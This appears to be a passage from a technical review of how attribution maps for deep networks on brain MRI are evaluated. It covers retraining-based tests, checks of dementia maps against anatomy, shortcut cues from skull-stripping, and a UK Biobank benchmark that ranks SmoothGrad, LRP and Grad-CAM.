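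Another of their results is relevant to the fMRI benchmark. When they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, so that the map was no longer specific to one answer, its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Much of a method's success in such a test may therefore come from separating evidence for the answer from evidence against it, which absolute gradients cannot do. Attention masking cannot be applied to the 3D convolutional networks of Thomas and colleagues because they have no attention mechanism.

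### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed Remove and Retrain to deal with unnatural inputs. The method trains new networks on images with replaced pixels, so that test images altered in the same way are no longer unfamiliar. A classifier of ImageNet photographs was 76.7 percent accurate on intact images, but only 0.5 percent accurate when a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.5 percent, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

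After retraining, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random order and no better than an edge filter. Two variants did far better by combining the maps of many noisy copies of an image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

Hooker and colleagues use artificial data to justify retraining. Only four of the 16 features contain the signal, but all 16 contain a strong shared distractor. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as an error in the test. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began removing informative features.

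But the 12 features are suppressor variables, like the heartbeat channel in the two-channel decoder, so removing them does damage the original model. The test without retraining gives accurate evidence about that model, while the test with retraining gives accurate evidence about the data. *GANMEX* (2020) also makes this distinction.

In the redundancy example with six voxels, removing the top three according to the brain map leaves no signal for a new network to learn. The faithful map's top three are voxel 1 and two of the other five at random, so nine times out of ten, removing them leaves a copy of the signal in voxel 2 or 3, which the new network uses. The brain map therefore scores better under retraining, the reverse of the occlusion test's result.

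The holes can also give the answer away. Suppose that the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, the tester cuts it out, and the new network reads the label from the position of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information. With $x'$ for the altered image, $C$ for the class and $M$ for the shape of the removed area:

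$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure, and the second is the information in the shape of the holes. The last term could cancel the second, but it is zero when the holes are plainly visible. The leak is large in practice. On a standard set of small photographs, networks given only the shapes of the holes were almost 80 percent accurate, compared with 85 percent for networks given the full images.

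Their remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the holes hard to see by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The test ranked eight attribution methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. The rank correlation between the two rankings was about 0 with a constant fill and about 0.6 with the new one. With the new fill, rankings with and without retraining also correlated at 0.84 or more, so retraining became unnecessary, and skipping it cut computing time by 99 percent. The fill may suit fMRI less well, because neighbouring voxels are so similar that averaging them could put back much of the signal the tester wanted to remove.

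Blurring an attribution map can improve its score on both tests, even though blurring uses neither the network nor the data and so cannot add information about either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that blurring improved the Remove and Retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. Networks retrained on photographs of birds with a random half of the pixels removed were 71 percent accurate, but only 28 percent accurate when the missing half was a single rectangle. Removing scattered pixels leaves traces of the whole image, whereas removing a rectangle can take out the entire bird. This may also be why the two successful variants in the benchmark of Hooker and colleagues did so well, since their maps seemed to remove whole objects.

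Brain maps from the general linear model are smooth too, partly because analysts blur the data before testing it. So an attribution map that resembles one could do well after retraining because of its shape, even if it contained little information about the decoder.

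## Dementia scans, plausible maps from control networks and cues left by preprocessing

Studies of dementia usually check attribution maps against anatomy. Dementia shrinks some parts of the brain more than others, the shrinkage is visible in structural MRI scans, and earlier research has established where it tends to occur. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 88 percent accuracy. They supported its LRP maps partly by noting that the highlighted areas, such as the hippocampus, match the literature. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* covers three such studies, all pointing to the hippocampus and nearby structures. At least two of them used scans from the same public collection, the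 Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), so their agreement is not fully independent.

The check can be very easy to pass. In *Dominating Alzheimer's disease diagnosis with deep learning on sMRI and DTI-MD*, Grad-CAM highlighted the cerebral cortex and the ventricles, and physicians on the team confirmed that both matter in Alzheimer's disease. But the cortex is the entire outer layer of the brain, so few maps would have failed. Böhle and colleagues found that a region's total score depended heavily on its size, so they also calculated the score per voxel and the ratio of patients' scores to healthy people's.

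### Overlap with 77 earlier studies

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, measured how well the maps matched known patterns of the disease instead of judging them by eye. They trained convolutional networks on ADNI scans from 250 people with Alzheimer's disease and 252 healthy people. The best design was 87.2 percent accurate, compared with 81.2 percent for the best linear support vector machine. They averaged each attribution method's maps over all 502 people and compared the average with a meta-analysis of 77 studies, none of which used ADNI. Those studies compared the amount of tissue at each voxel between patients and healthy people and reported 773 locations where it differed. The meta-analysis blurred each location and kept the areas where the locations clustered more than chance would predict.

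To compare two maps, the team marked the voxels above a threshold in each. With $A$ and $B$ for the two sets of marked voxels, the Dice overlap is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the two sets are the same size, a Dice overlap of 0.55 means that 55 percent of each lies inside the other.

| Map | Best overlap | Blur needed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm |
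| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 8 mm |
| LRP | 0.502 | 7 mm |
| Support vector machine weights | 0.479 | 12 mm |

These numbers are far better than chance. If the reference areas covered 5 percent of the brain, for example, a map that marked the whole brain would score about 0.10. But the numbers are biased upward, because for each one the team tried 850 combinations of blur and threshold and kept the one that best matched the reference map. Blurring alone raised the support vector machine's overlap by more than 0.3. Wang and colleagues justify the search by pointing out that the meta-analysis is itself blurred by an unknown amount.

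They also simulated a disease by brightening the hippocampus in half of a set of noisy scans. Integrated Gradients again had the largest overlap, 0.70 when all the scans came from one person's brain and 0.80 when they came from 250 people. The support vector machine's weights had slightly lower overlaps of 0.69 and 0.74. These results confirm that the methods can find a planted change, but because the change was a brightening, a map that merely followed brightness would have had an advantage.

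*Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2025), a later abstract from the team, reports an overlap of only 0.363 for the support vector machine's activation patterns, lower than for its weights. This is odd if overlap measures how well a map shows where the signal is, because activation patterns are designed to show that. One possible reason is that the disease affects tissue well beyond the places where reported locations cluster, so a map that correctly showed widespread shrinkage would have a lower overlap. The team takes the low figure as evidence that deep networks learn more meaningful representations than linear models, but the reference map may instead favour concentrated patterns.

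The more basic gap is that every map in the comparison came from a classifier trained on the same diagnoses. Without knowing the overlap for a map from a network never trained on dementia, we cannot say how much of the 0.55 is due to dementia.

### Control networks as a baseline

Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, compared LRP maps with a new meta-analysis built from 3,692 reported locations in 124 articles. They collected scans of 854 people with dementia and 854 healthy people, matched by scanning site, age and sex. Their networks told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.908 on people left out of training. For the comparison, they averaged the LRP maps of the 697 patients whom the networks classified correctly, keeping only positive scores.

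They then made three more average maps that should have had no particular connection with dementia:

- **Sex:** maps from a network trained to predict sex, which had an AUC of 0.956.
- **Random weights:** maps from an untrained network. The team expected these to follow the brightness of the scan.
- **Random images:** maps from the dementia network when its input was noise with the same mean and spread as a real scan.

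They correlated each map with the reference map, voxel by voxel. They also ran an occlusion test on the dementia network. At each of 20 steps, they found the highest-scoring voxel that remained in a map and replaced a cube of 15 by 15 by 15 voxels around it with noise. The occlusion score is the average fall in the predicted probability of dementia:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{i=1}^{20} \left(\hat y_0 - \hat y_i\right)$$

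| Source of the map | Correlation with the reference map | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia network | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| Sex network | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Random weights | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Random images | 0.12 | −0.001 |

Much of the apparent anatomical agreement is therefore unrelated to dementia. A network with random weights gets a correlation of 0.40, and training it to recognise sex barely changes this. If a paper had reported a correlation of 0.41 for its dementia network without controls, many readers would probably have accepted it as moderate support.

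Only the excess over the controls is evidence that the map reflects dementia, and here it is substantial. The sex map explains 17 percent of the variance in the reference map ($0.41^2$), and the dementia map explains 41 percent ($0.64^2$). A regression on both maps explains at least 41 percent, so the dementia map adds at least 24 percentage points to what the sex map explains, however similar the two maps are.

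Some of the controls' agreement with the reference map may come from the outline of the brain. The team set all scores outside the brain to zero, and the reference map is empty there too. If the brain filled a quarter of the volume and two maps were unrelated inside it, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean there, their correlation over the whole volume would be 0.43. The random images had no background, which may partly explain why their maps agreed with the reference so much less. Restricting the correlation to voxels inside the brain would remove this effect.

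Two further controls would make the excess easier to interpret. The dementia networks started from the weights of a network trained to predict age, and ageing also shrinks the brain, so some of the agreement may have existed before any training on dementia. Maps from the age network would show how much. Maps from several random networks and several sex networks would show how much the control correlations vary.

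The sex map scores about two-thirds as high as the dementia map on anatomical agreement but only 4 percent as high on the occlusion test. The usual worry that the network has never seen such damaged scans is weaker here because the team added similar cubes of noise during training. But Leonardsen and colleagues point out that the test is somewhat circular. It measures how well each map identifies what the dementia network depends on, and only one of the maps was computed from that network and the same scans. The result is good evidence that the dementia map is faithful to its network, but it doesn't show whether the highlighted tissue is diseased.

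In the anatomical check, the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus scored highest in both the dementia map and the reference map, but the hippocampus was missing from the dementia map's top regions. Leonardsen and colleagues found this surprising. They think the network detects shrinkage from the gaps around a structure, so LRP places the scores near the hippocampus rather than in it. This explanation may well be right, but the hippocampus is a weak test of the map if highlighting it counts as confirmation and its absence can be explained technically.

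They also tested, without relying on known anatomy, whether the maps helped predict which of 1,138 people with mild cognitive impairment, a possible precursor of dementia, would develop dementia. The network's output alone predicted this five years ahead with an AUC of 0.889, and adding a summary of the maps raised the AUC to 0.903. The improvement is small, and a summary of the sex network's maps might have helped too, since it also describes the shape of the brain. Still, this kind of test could in principle support a map that did not match the literature.

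### The outline left by skull-stripping

Controls of this kind cannot show why the dementia network relies on a region. The network may be responding to the disease or to something else in the dataset that accompanies the diagnosis. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, studied a cue that researchers may introduce themselves. Skull-stripping, the removal of the skull and scalp from a scan, leaves a sharp edge between the brain and the black background. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, after the psychologist Oskar Pfungst and a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Pfungst discovered that the horse was responding to unwitting cues from his trainer.

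The team used 990 ADNI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched by age and sex and aligned to a standard brain. They wanted to separate the contributions of tissue texture, the volume and shape of the brain, and the outline. To remove texture, they turned every voxel black or white, depending on whether its brightness passed a threshold. They used three thresholds, set as percentages of white matter's typical brightness, and prepared each version with and without the skull. They trained the same small network up to 30 times on each of the eight versions. The table gives the average accuracy.

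| Version of the scan | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten points, while reducing the stripped scans to pure black and white lowered it by at most 3.5 points. At the lowest threshold, a stripped scan is close to a white silhouette of the brain, yet accuracy was still 78.1 percent. Higher thresholds also reveal the ventricles and then the hippocampus, which raised accuracy only slightly. The shape of the brain is therefore enough for most of this network's accuracy, and the contrast between grey and white matter adds little.

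This shows what a newly trained network can learn from each version, which is not quite the same as what the original network uses. To connect the two, Tinauer and colleagues compared LRP maps. Maps from networks trained on black-and-white stripped scans had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with maps from the network trained on ordinary stripped scans, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for networks trained on whole-head scans. But all the stripped scans share the same sharp edge, and the team used the form of LRP that passes on only positive contributions, which produces maps that depend heavily on the early layers. Networks that used different information could therefore have had similar maps. Giving the original network a scan with a slightly altered outline would test more directly what it uses.

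The experiment does not establish whether the outline is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and alignment to a standard brain removes only part of the difference, so the network may be using a real, though not very specific, consequence of the disease. But part of the cue is an artefact if the skull-stripping software cuts in a different place when the brain has shrunk, for example by leaving in more of the surrounding fluid. Some of the useful shape is evidently in the anatomy, because the whole-head scans at the highest threshold gave 78.0 percent without any skull-stripping.

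Either way, a bright rim on a map may mean that the network detected the position of an edge rather than damage to the cortex. Tinauer and colleagues suggest using scans that measure a physical property of tissue. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), for example, used maps of how quickly the MRI signal decays.

Wang and colleagues and Leonardsen and colleagues also used skull-stripped scans. Leonardsen and colleagues' controls do not rule out the outline as a cue, because all the networks received stripped scans but only the dementia network could improve its predictions by using differences in outline between patients and healthy people. Their highest-scoring regions lie deep in the brain or on its inner side, away from most of the outer edge, which is mildly reassuring.

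At least one later study treated a rim in its attribution map with caution. Chen (2025), in *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models*, trained a classifier on skull-stripped scans from 1,112 people with and without autism, and reached 76 percent accuracy on scans from hospitals left out of training. The Grad-CAM map was brightest in a rim along the outer edge of the cortex. Chen names skull-stripping, alignment and resizing as possible causes and describes the rim as "model-behavior evidence, not a definitive neuroanatomical finding". This distinction is right, but the paper does not keep to it throughout. The abstract says that the model highlighted midline frontal, temporal and parietal regions, broadly in line with earlier findings on autism. Chen also argues, fairly, that the pattern is not an artefact of single slices because it appears from three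 viewing angles. But all three views come from the same three-dimensional map, so they cannot show whether preprocessing caused the rim.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Chen could question the rim because it looked like an edge. Many shortcuts in medical data have no such recognisable shape. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) describes a widely used set of brain tumour scans in which the bias probably came from how radiologists had picked the slices. Neither cue has to be in a particular spot that a map could highlight.

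In their experiment with hospital tags on X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues also considered an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and inspects only X-rays without one. Maps of these X-rays cannot highlight the tag, so the engineer could notice the problem only if the maps looked wrong in some other way. To test this, the team compared maps from tag-reliant and ordinary networks on these X-rays. For the hand X-rays, the structural similarity between the two was 0.75 with guided backpropagation, which would give the engineer little reason for concern. It was only 0.35 to 0.39 with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but two ordinary networks with different starting weights might differ as much, and the engineer would have no ordinary network to compare with.

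They also tested people. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants had been told about possible shortcuts. Here are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on one:

| Participants received | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
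|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Ratings were a point lower with SmoothGrad maps than with predictions alone, so the maps may have raised some doubt. But the rating with maps was a neutral 3, and telling people about shortcuts did not lower it. Participants clearly rejected the classifier only when they were told about shortcuts and given scores for named concepts, including the shortcut itself. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, if they look at images containing it and at the class it predicts.

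*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. It evaluates them by comparing explanations from networks that rely on a shortcut with those from networks that do not. This can show that the explanations contain information about whether a network relies on the shortcut, but a researcher with one suspect network still needs a clean one for comparison.

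Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, built such a comparison into a method called OSCAR. It uses three networks, which in their brain-scan experiment were:

- **The network under test,** trained to detect Alzheimer's disease on ADNI scans in which diagnosis and sex almost coincided: 859 scans of healthy women and 459 of men with the disease, but only 21 of healthy men and 8 of women with the disease.
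- **A balanced network,** trained to detect the disease on a much more even mixture.
- **A sex network,** trained on the same scans as the balanced network to predict sex.

For each network, they ranked 95 brain regions by their average Grad-CAM score in each scan and took the median rank over all test scans. They then calculated the partial correlation between the rankings of the tested network $T$ and the sex network $S$, which removes whatever the balanced network $B$ can explain:

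$$\rho_{TS \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TS} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{SB}^2)}}$$

It was 0.89. Leonardsen and colleagues used a sex-classification network to find out how much agreement to expect without dementia, and OSCAR uses one to detect reliance on sex.

A positive partial correlation alone would be weak evidence. If all three rankings correlated at 0.6 with one another merely because the networks have the same architecture and receive the same kind of scan, the partial correlation would still be $(0.6 - 0.36)/0.64 = 0.375$. But when the three correlations are equal and positive, the partial correlation is always below 0.5, so 0.89 means that the tested network resembles the sex network in a way that the balanced network does not. The evidence is stronger for two other datasets. As the team gradually added exceptions to the link between sex and the label, the partial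 correlation fell towards zero for chest X-rays and below zero for photographs of faces.

In the face photographs, they also gave the suspect regions less weight inside the network and regions tied to the task more. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21 to 75 percent in one architecture and from 17 to 38 percent in the other. When they applied the weights to the wrong places, that group's accuracy averaged 21 and 27 percent, respectively. This is good evidence that the regions mattered to the network's decisions. The reweighting helped much less with the chest X-rays, where accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 26 to 30 percent in one architecture and fell slightly in the other. They did not try it on brain scans.

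OSCAR can find cues that people cannot see, such as a person's sex, which even experts generally cannot tell from a brain scan. But someone has to suspect sex, have it recorded for every scan and find enough exceptions to train a balanced network. Grouping maps, which led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the padding around their aeroplane images, does not require a suspected cue, but someone must still recognise that a cluster is odd. A shortcut that happened to lie over the hippocampus would probably be mistaken for a discovery about Alzheimer's disease.

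## UK Biobank brain scans with targets tied to known regions

Attribution methods can disagree about the direction of an effect as well as its location. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to predict age from the brain scans of healthy people, then applied it to 142 people with multiple sclerosis and to matched controls. Both the disease and ageing enlarge the ventricles. In maps from LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the area around the ventricles raised the predicted age more in patients than in controls, so the network seemed to treat the effects of the disease as ageing. Maps from SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and gradient times input showed the same area mattering less in patients, as if the network gave less weight to changes caused by the disease. A second network with different starting weights produced the same disagreement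 between methods.

Siegel and colleagues argue that these accounts cannot both be true. In principle they could be, because a gradient measures sensitivity and LRP measures contribution, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out. If the predicted age stops rising once the ventricles are large, the ventricles have a small gradient but a large contribution. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because DeepLIFT also credits inputs whose effect has levelled off, and it agreed with SmoothGrad.

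### Targets that depend on one region

The team needed tasks with a known answer to find out which methods to trust. The UK Biobank publishes measures computed from its scans, such as the volume of the hippocampus. But a network trained to predict this volume could estimate it from the ventricles instead of measuring the hippocampus, because the sizes of brain structures are correlated. If a map then highlighted the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the network had used them or the method had failed.

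Siegel and colleagues left the scans unaltered and changed the targets:

1. Collect many other brain measures (from a pool of 99 for structures below the cortex and 444 for the cortex), leaving out all those of the target structure.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the main patterns in which these measures vary together.
3. Predict the target measure from these patterns with a linear regression, and keep only the part that the regression cannot predict.

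They removed 15 to 75 patterns for structures below the cortex and 100 to 425 for the cortex, choosing the number by eye from maps of where the scans still correlated with the target.

To check the result, they set the target region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on what was left. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$). The last column shows how many of the voxels significantly correlated with the corrected target were in or near the region.

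| Target | Raw measure | Corrected measure | Corrected, region removed | Correlated voxels in or near region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |
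| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 96% |

The correction clearly failed for the brain stem, whose volume remained partly predictable. For the two thickness measures, 40 to 48 percent of the correlated voxels lay elsewhere. These correlations are probably weak, since the new networks could not use them. In a sample of 5,000 scans, even a correlation that explains less than 1 percent of the variance can be statistically significant.

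Descriptions differ on how much tissue the team removed. One gives a margin of 20 millimetres around the region and another gives 2. For a ball-shaped region 2 centimetres across, the wider margin would mean removing 27 times the region's own volume. If the wider margin is right, the test shows only that tissue more than 2 centimetres from the region does not predict the target by itself.

### Hits and false alarms

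The team trained a 3D ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, for each target. They took absolute scores, blurred each map by 4 millimetres and kept only the top 1 percent. A hit means the target was among the three highest-scoring regions, which would happen about 3 percent of the time by chance. A false alarm means something more than 2 centimetres from the target scored higher than 99 percent of the voxels within that distance. The LRP column gives the range over four versions.

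| Target | False alarms, LRP | False alarms, SmoothGrad | Hits, Grad-CAM | Hits, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum | 11–45% | 1% | 71% | 99% |
| Putamen | 26–48% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Hippocampus | 41–72% | 0% | 6% | 99% |
| Caudate | 29–59% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Postcentral gyrus | 63–86% | 22% | 14% | 100% |
| Short insular gyrus | 86–99% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus | 8–22% | 2% | 61% | 99% |
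| Orbital gyrus | 23–35% | 5% | 68% | 99% |

SmoothGrad also had significantly higher relevance mass accuracy (the share of the total score inside the region) than every version of LRP and Grad-CAM. Siegel and colleagues count gradient times input and DeepLIFT as reliable too. In their main charts, they rescale the scores for each task so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, which shows the order of the methods but hides how far apart they are.

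Grad-CAM's coarse resolution does not fully explain its failures. Using an earlier, finer layer raised its hit rate for the pallidum from 71 to 90 percent but lowered it for the caudate from 84 to 8 percent. Part of the problem may be that standard Grad-CAM keeps only evidence that raises the output, so an unusually small caudate that lowers the prediction could disappear from the map.

The team then tried more realistic tasks. They invented two diseases, one defined by a large gyrus rectus and a small caudate. The networks diagnosed them with 83 and 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for always answering "healthy". Another network predicted the total volume of white matter lesions with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and the team compared its maps with each person's lesions. SmoothGrad located the lesions best, though its maps for individual people were less sharp than those for the single-region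 targets.

There was no known answer for brain age, so the test was how many of each person's 17 highest-scoring regions were among 17 that a 2011 meta-analysis had linked to ageing. SmoothGrad did well again, but the test is strange. The list contains most of the large structures in the brain, including "cerebral cortex" as a single entry, while the ranking covers 101 regions, including many individual folds of the cortex. A map that correctly highlighted several of those folds would therefore score badly.

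### What the rest of the brain contributes

Siegel and colleagues say that any score outside the target region is a failure of the attribution method, because the prediction depends solely on that region. Their masking test does not establish that the prediction depends only on the region. The raw measure is $r = g + u$, where $g$ is the part the regression can predict from the rest of the brain and $u$ is the remainder, which serves as the corrected target. The network gets $r$ from the region and $g$ from the rest of the brain, so its best prediction is $r - g$, which uses both.

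This case has the same structure as the two-channel decoder of Haufe and colleagues, with the rest of the brain in place of the heartbeat channel. If $g$ and $u$ are independent and have equal variance, the region alone explains half of the variance in the target, the rest alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. Removing the region would therefore reduce $R^2$ to zero even if the network relied heavily on the rest of the brain.

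In its supplement, the team acknowledges that other regions may act as suppressor variables, but argues that maps in biomedicine should prioritize regions directly related to the target. That preference is reasonable for someone studying the brain, but it means the benchmark favors maps of informative features, and a map that is faithful to the network could score lower. Blanking out everything except the known region would show how much the network relies on the rest of the scan.

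Suppressors probably do not explain LRP's poor results, though. Gradients also highlight suppressors, but SmoothGrad and gradient times input did well on the same networks. If those networks had depended strongly on the ventricles to estimate $g$, these methods should have highlighted the ventricles too.

The benchmark is also good evidence that SmoothGrad's maps depend on training. All the single-region tasks use the same kind of scan, yet the highest scores fell in the correct region for each target. A map that only followed brightness or edges would have highlighted the same places every time. This partly answers a concern from the mental-state benchmark, where SmoothGrad's maps changed too little after randomization.

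It does not show how faithful SmoothGrad is when several regions contain the same information, as they often do in disease, because the correction deliberately removes this redundancy.

### Which rules of LRP failed

All four versions of LRP in the benchmark treat positive and negative contributions separately in most layers. Two of them use a rule called α2β1, which assigns 2 times the unit's relevance to the positive contributions and −1 times to the negative ones. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3 and −0.01, so its output and its relevance are both 2.99. Basic LRP assigns these inputs scores of 3 and −0.01. The α2β1 rule assigns them 5.98 and −2.99, so the input that barely affected the output gets a score half the size of the score for the input that determined it. The other two versions ignore negative contributions in these layers, which is also a poor fit for predicting a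 quantity that can go down as well as up.

Changing only the first layer's rule, so that it shares relevance equally among its inputs, reduced false alarms on all eight targets, for example from 28 to 11 percent for the pallidum. Equal sharing ignores the weights, so it may have reduced false alarms merely by smoothing the map. Sarpong and Commey note that some LRP rules can assign relevance to an input the model does not use.

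Basic LRP, which is the same as gradient times input here, performed well. The results fit the theory of Sixt and colleagues, who had found that basic LRP and DeepLIFT were exceptions among methods that produce nearly the same map for every class. Siegel and colleagues conclude that the LRP framework is not fundamentally flawed but needs rules adapted to brain scans. They suspect that the usual rules favour sharp boundaries, such as the edges of the ventricles, and mishandle negative evidence, and that extreme brightness values amplify the scores. They have not yet separated these causes, and they moved their analysis of LRP's settings to another manuscript.

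Two of LRP's developers, Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, discussed the implementation with the team. Samek had also worked on *Towards the interpretability of deep learning models for multi-modal neuroimaging* (Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues, 2022), which used LRP to find the brain features behind age predictions for 2,637 people. A later paper on brain age, *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025), related each person's relevance map to measured features of the ageing brain. Such associations are useful, but a map that followed contrast would also vary with anatomy. The benchmark also revises an earlier view within its own team. Kerstin Ritter, one of its senior authors, also co-wrote the study by Böhle and colleagues, who saw high potential in LRP for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease but warned that the maps were sensitive to its settings.

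Recent guidance puts more weight on the choice of LRP rule. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* says that researchers should justify the rule for each layer, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) asks them to report it. With careful tuning, LRP can outperform SmoothGrad in other settings. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), one LRP rule had a localization score of 0.711 and another 0.603, compared with 0.549 for SmoothGrad. The exact rules used in earlier brain studies, including Leonardsen and colleagues' work on dementia, therefore matter more than the name of the method.

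### The reversed ranking on photographs

To test whether brain scans were the problem, Siegel and colleagues applied the same methods to a 2D ResNet-50 on 7,769 ImageNet photographs and scored the maps against outlines of the labelled objects. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad doing worse.

They attribute this to a domain mismatch. Grad-CAM uses the late layers, where a photograph classifier combines edges and textures into whole objects. A white matter lesion is an area of abnormal brightness, often small, so there may be no such hierarchy for Grad-CAM to use. Researchers had also tuned LRP's rules to produce clean outlines of objects in photographs.

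This explanation is plausible, but the two tests differ in more than the type of image. The brain networks mostly predict quantities, while the photograph network picks a class. For photographs, the team also discarded all negative scores instead of taking absolute values. This particularly hurts gradients. If darkening a black cat makes the network more certain that it is a cat, the gradient there is negative and is discarded. The answer keys also differ, since an ImageNet photograph usually has one prominent object, and a map that highlights prominent things for every class will score well. LRP's high score on photographs may therefore come from the same fault that causes its false alarms on brains.

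A smaller experiment provides cleaner evidence that the data affect the ranking of methods. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) placed two small round lesions on either artificial noise or real MRI slices, keeping the lesions and the network design the same. Gradients located the lesions well on both backgrounds. Basic LRP did well on MRI slices and less well on noise, while PatternNet did better on noise. Gradients and basic LRP also marked lesions in some images that had none, mostly MRI slices. The published scores exclude these mistakes because they cover only images with lesions.

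### Comparison with artificial lesions

Besides the background, a network's earlier training can affect results on such a benchmark. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) tested this effect in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*. They created the task with compact and irregular lesions that Gjølbye and colleagues later used to test PatternLocal. Some of their networks had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and others to tell men's brain scans from women's. The ImageNet networks were more accurate, but among equally accurate networks, those first trained on brain scans gave better maps for every method. Map quality also varied greatly between slices, even when every network had classified the slice correctly.

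Siegel and colleagues object that inserting lesions turns the task into detecting artificial patterns. Here, both classes also have bright lesions and the answer key contains all of them, so a map could score well by marking bright spots without reflecting how the network judges their shape. Targets tied to regions avoid this because the same scan has a different correct answer for each target. However, Oliveira and colleagues compared every method with edge filters and an untrained network, and similar baselines would make the new benchmark's scores easier to interpret.

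Researchers can also leave the inputs unchanged by simulating the outcome, as Chen and colleagues did with their leukaemia genes. *Individualized lesion-symptom mapping* took real lesion maps from 821 patients at a memory clinic and generated artificial cognitive scores from lesions in chosen places. Because the formula for the scores contains only those places, the network can predict the scores without using the rest of the brain to correct them. But the lesions are still correlated with one another, so the network could use one in place of another. Siegel and colleagues set out to remove this ambiguity.

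### Advice for new studies

Siegel and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad for locating the features behind a prediction, followed by the blurring and cut-off they used. They advise caution with Grad-CAM and consider standard LRP provisional until someone develops suitable rules. Anyone using another method can first test it on region-specific targets.

They prefer SmoothGrad to gradient times input and DeepLIFT because it needs no baseline. A value of zero in a brain scan usually means that there is no brain there, and they consider an average brain an arbitrary reference. However, a doctor cannot use SmoothGrad to find out how many years a patient's ventricles added to the predicted age. The cut-off can also mislead, because keeping only the top 1 percent of scores makes every map look concentrated, even for a disease that affects the whole brain.

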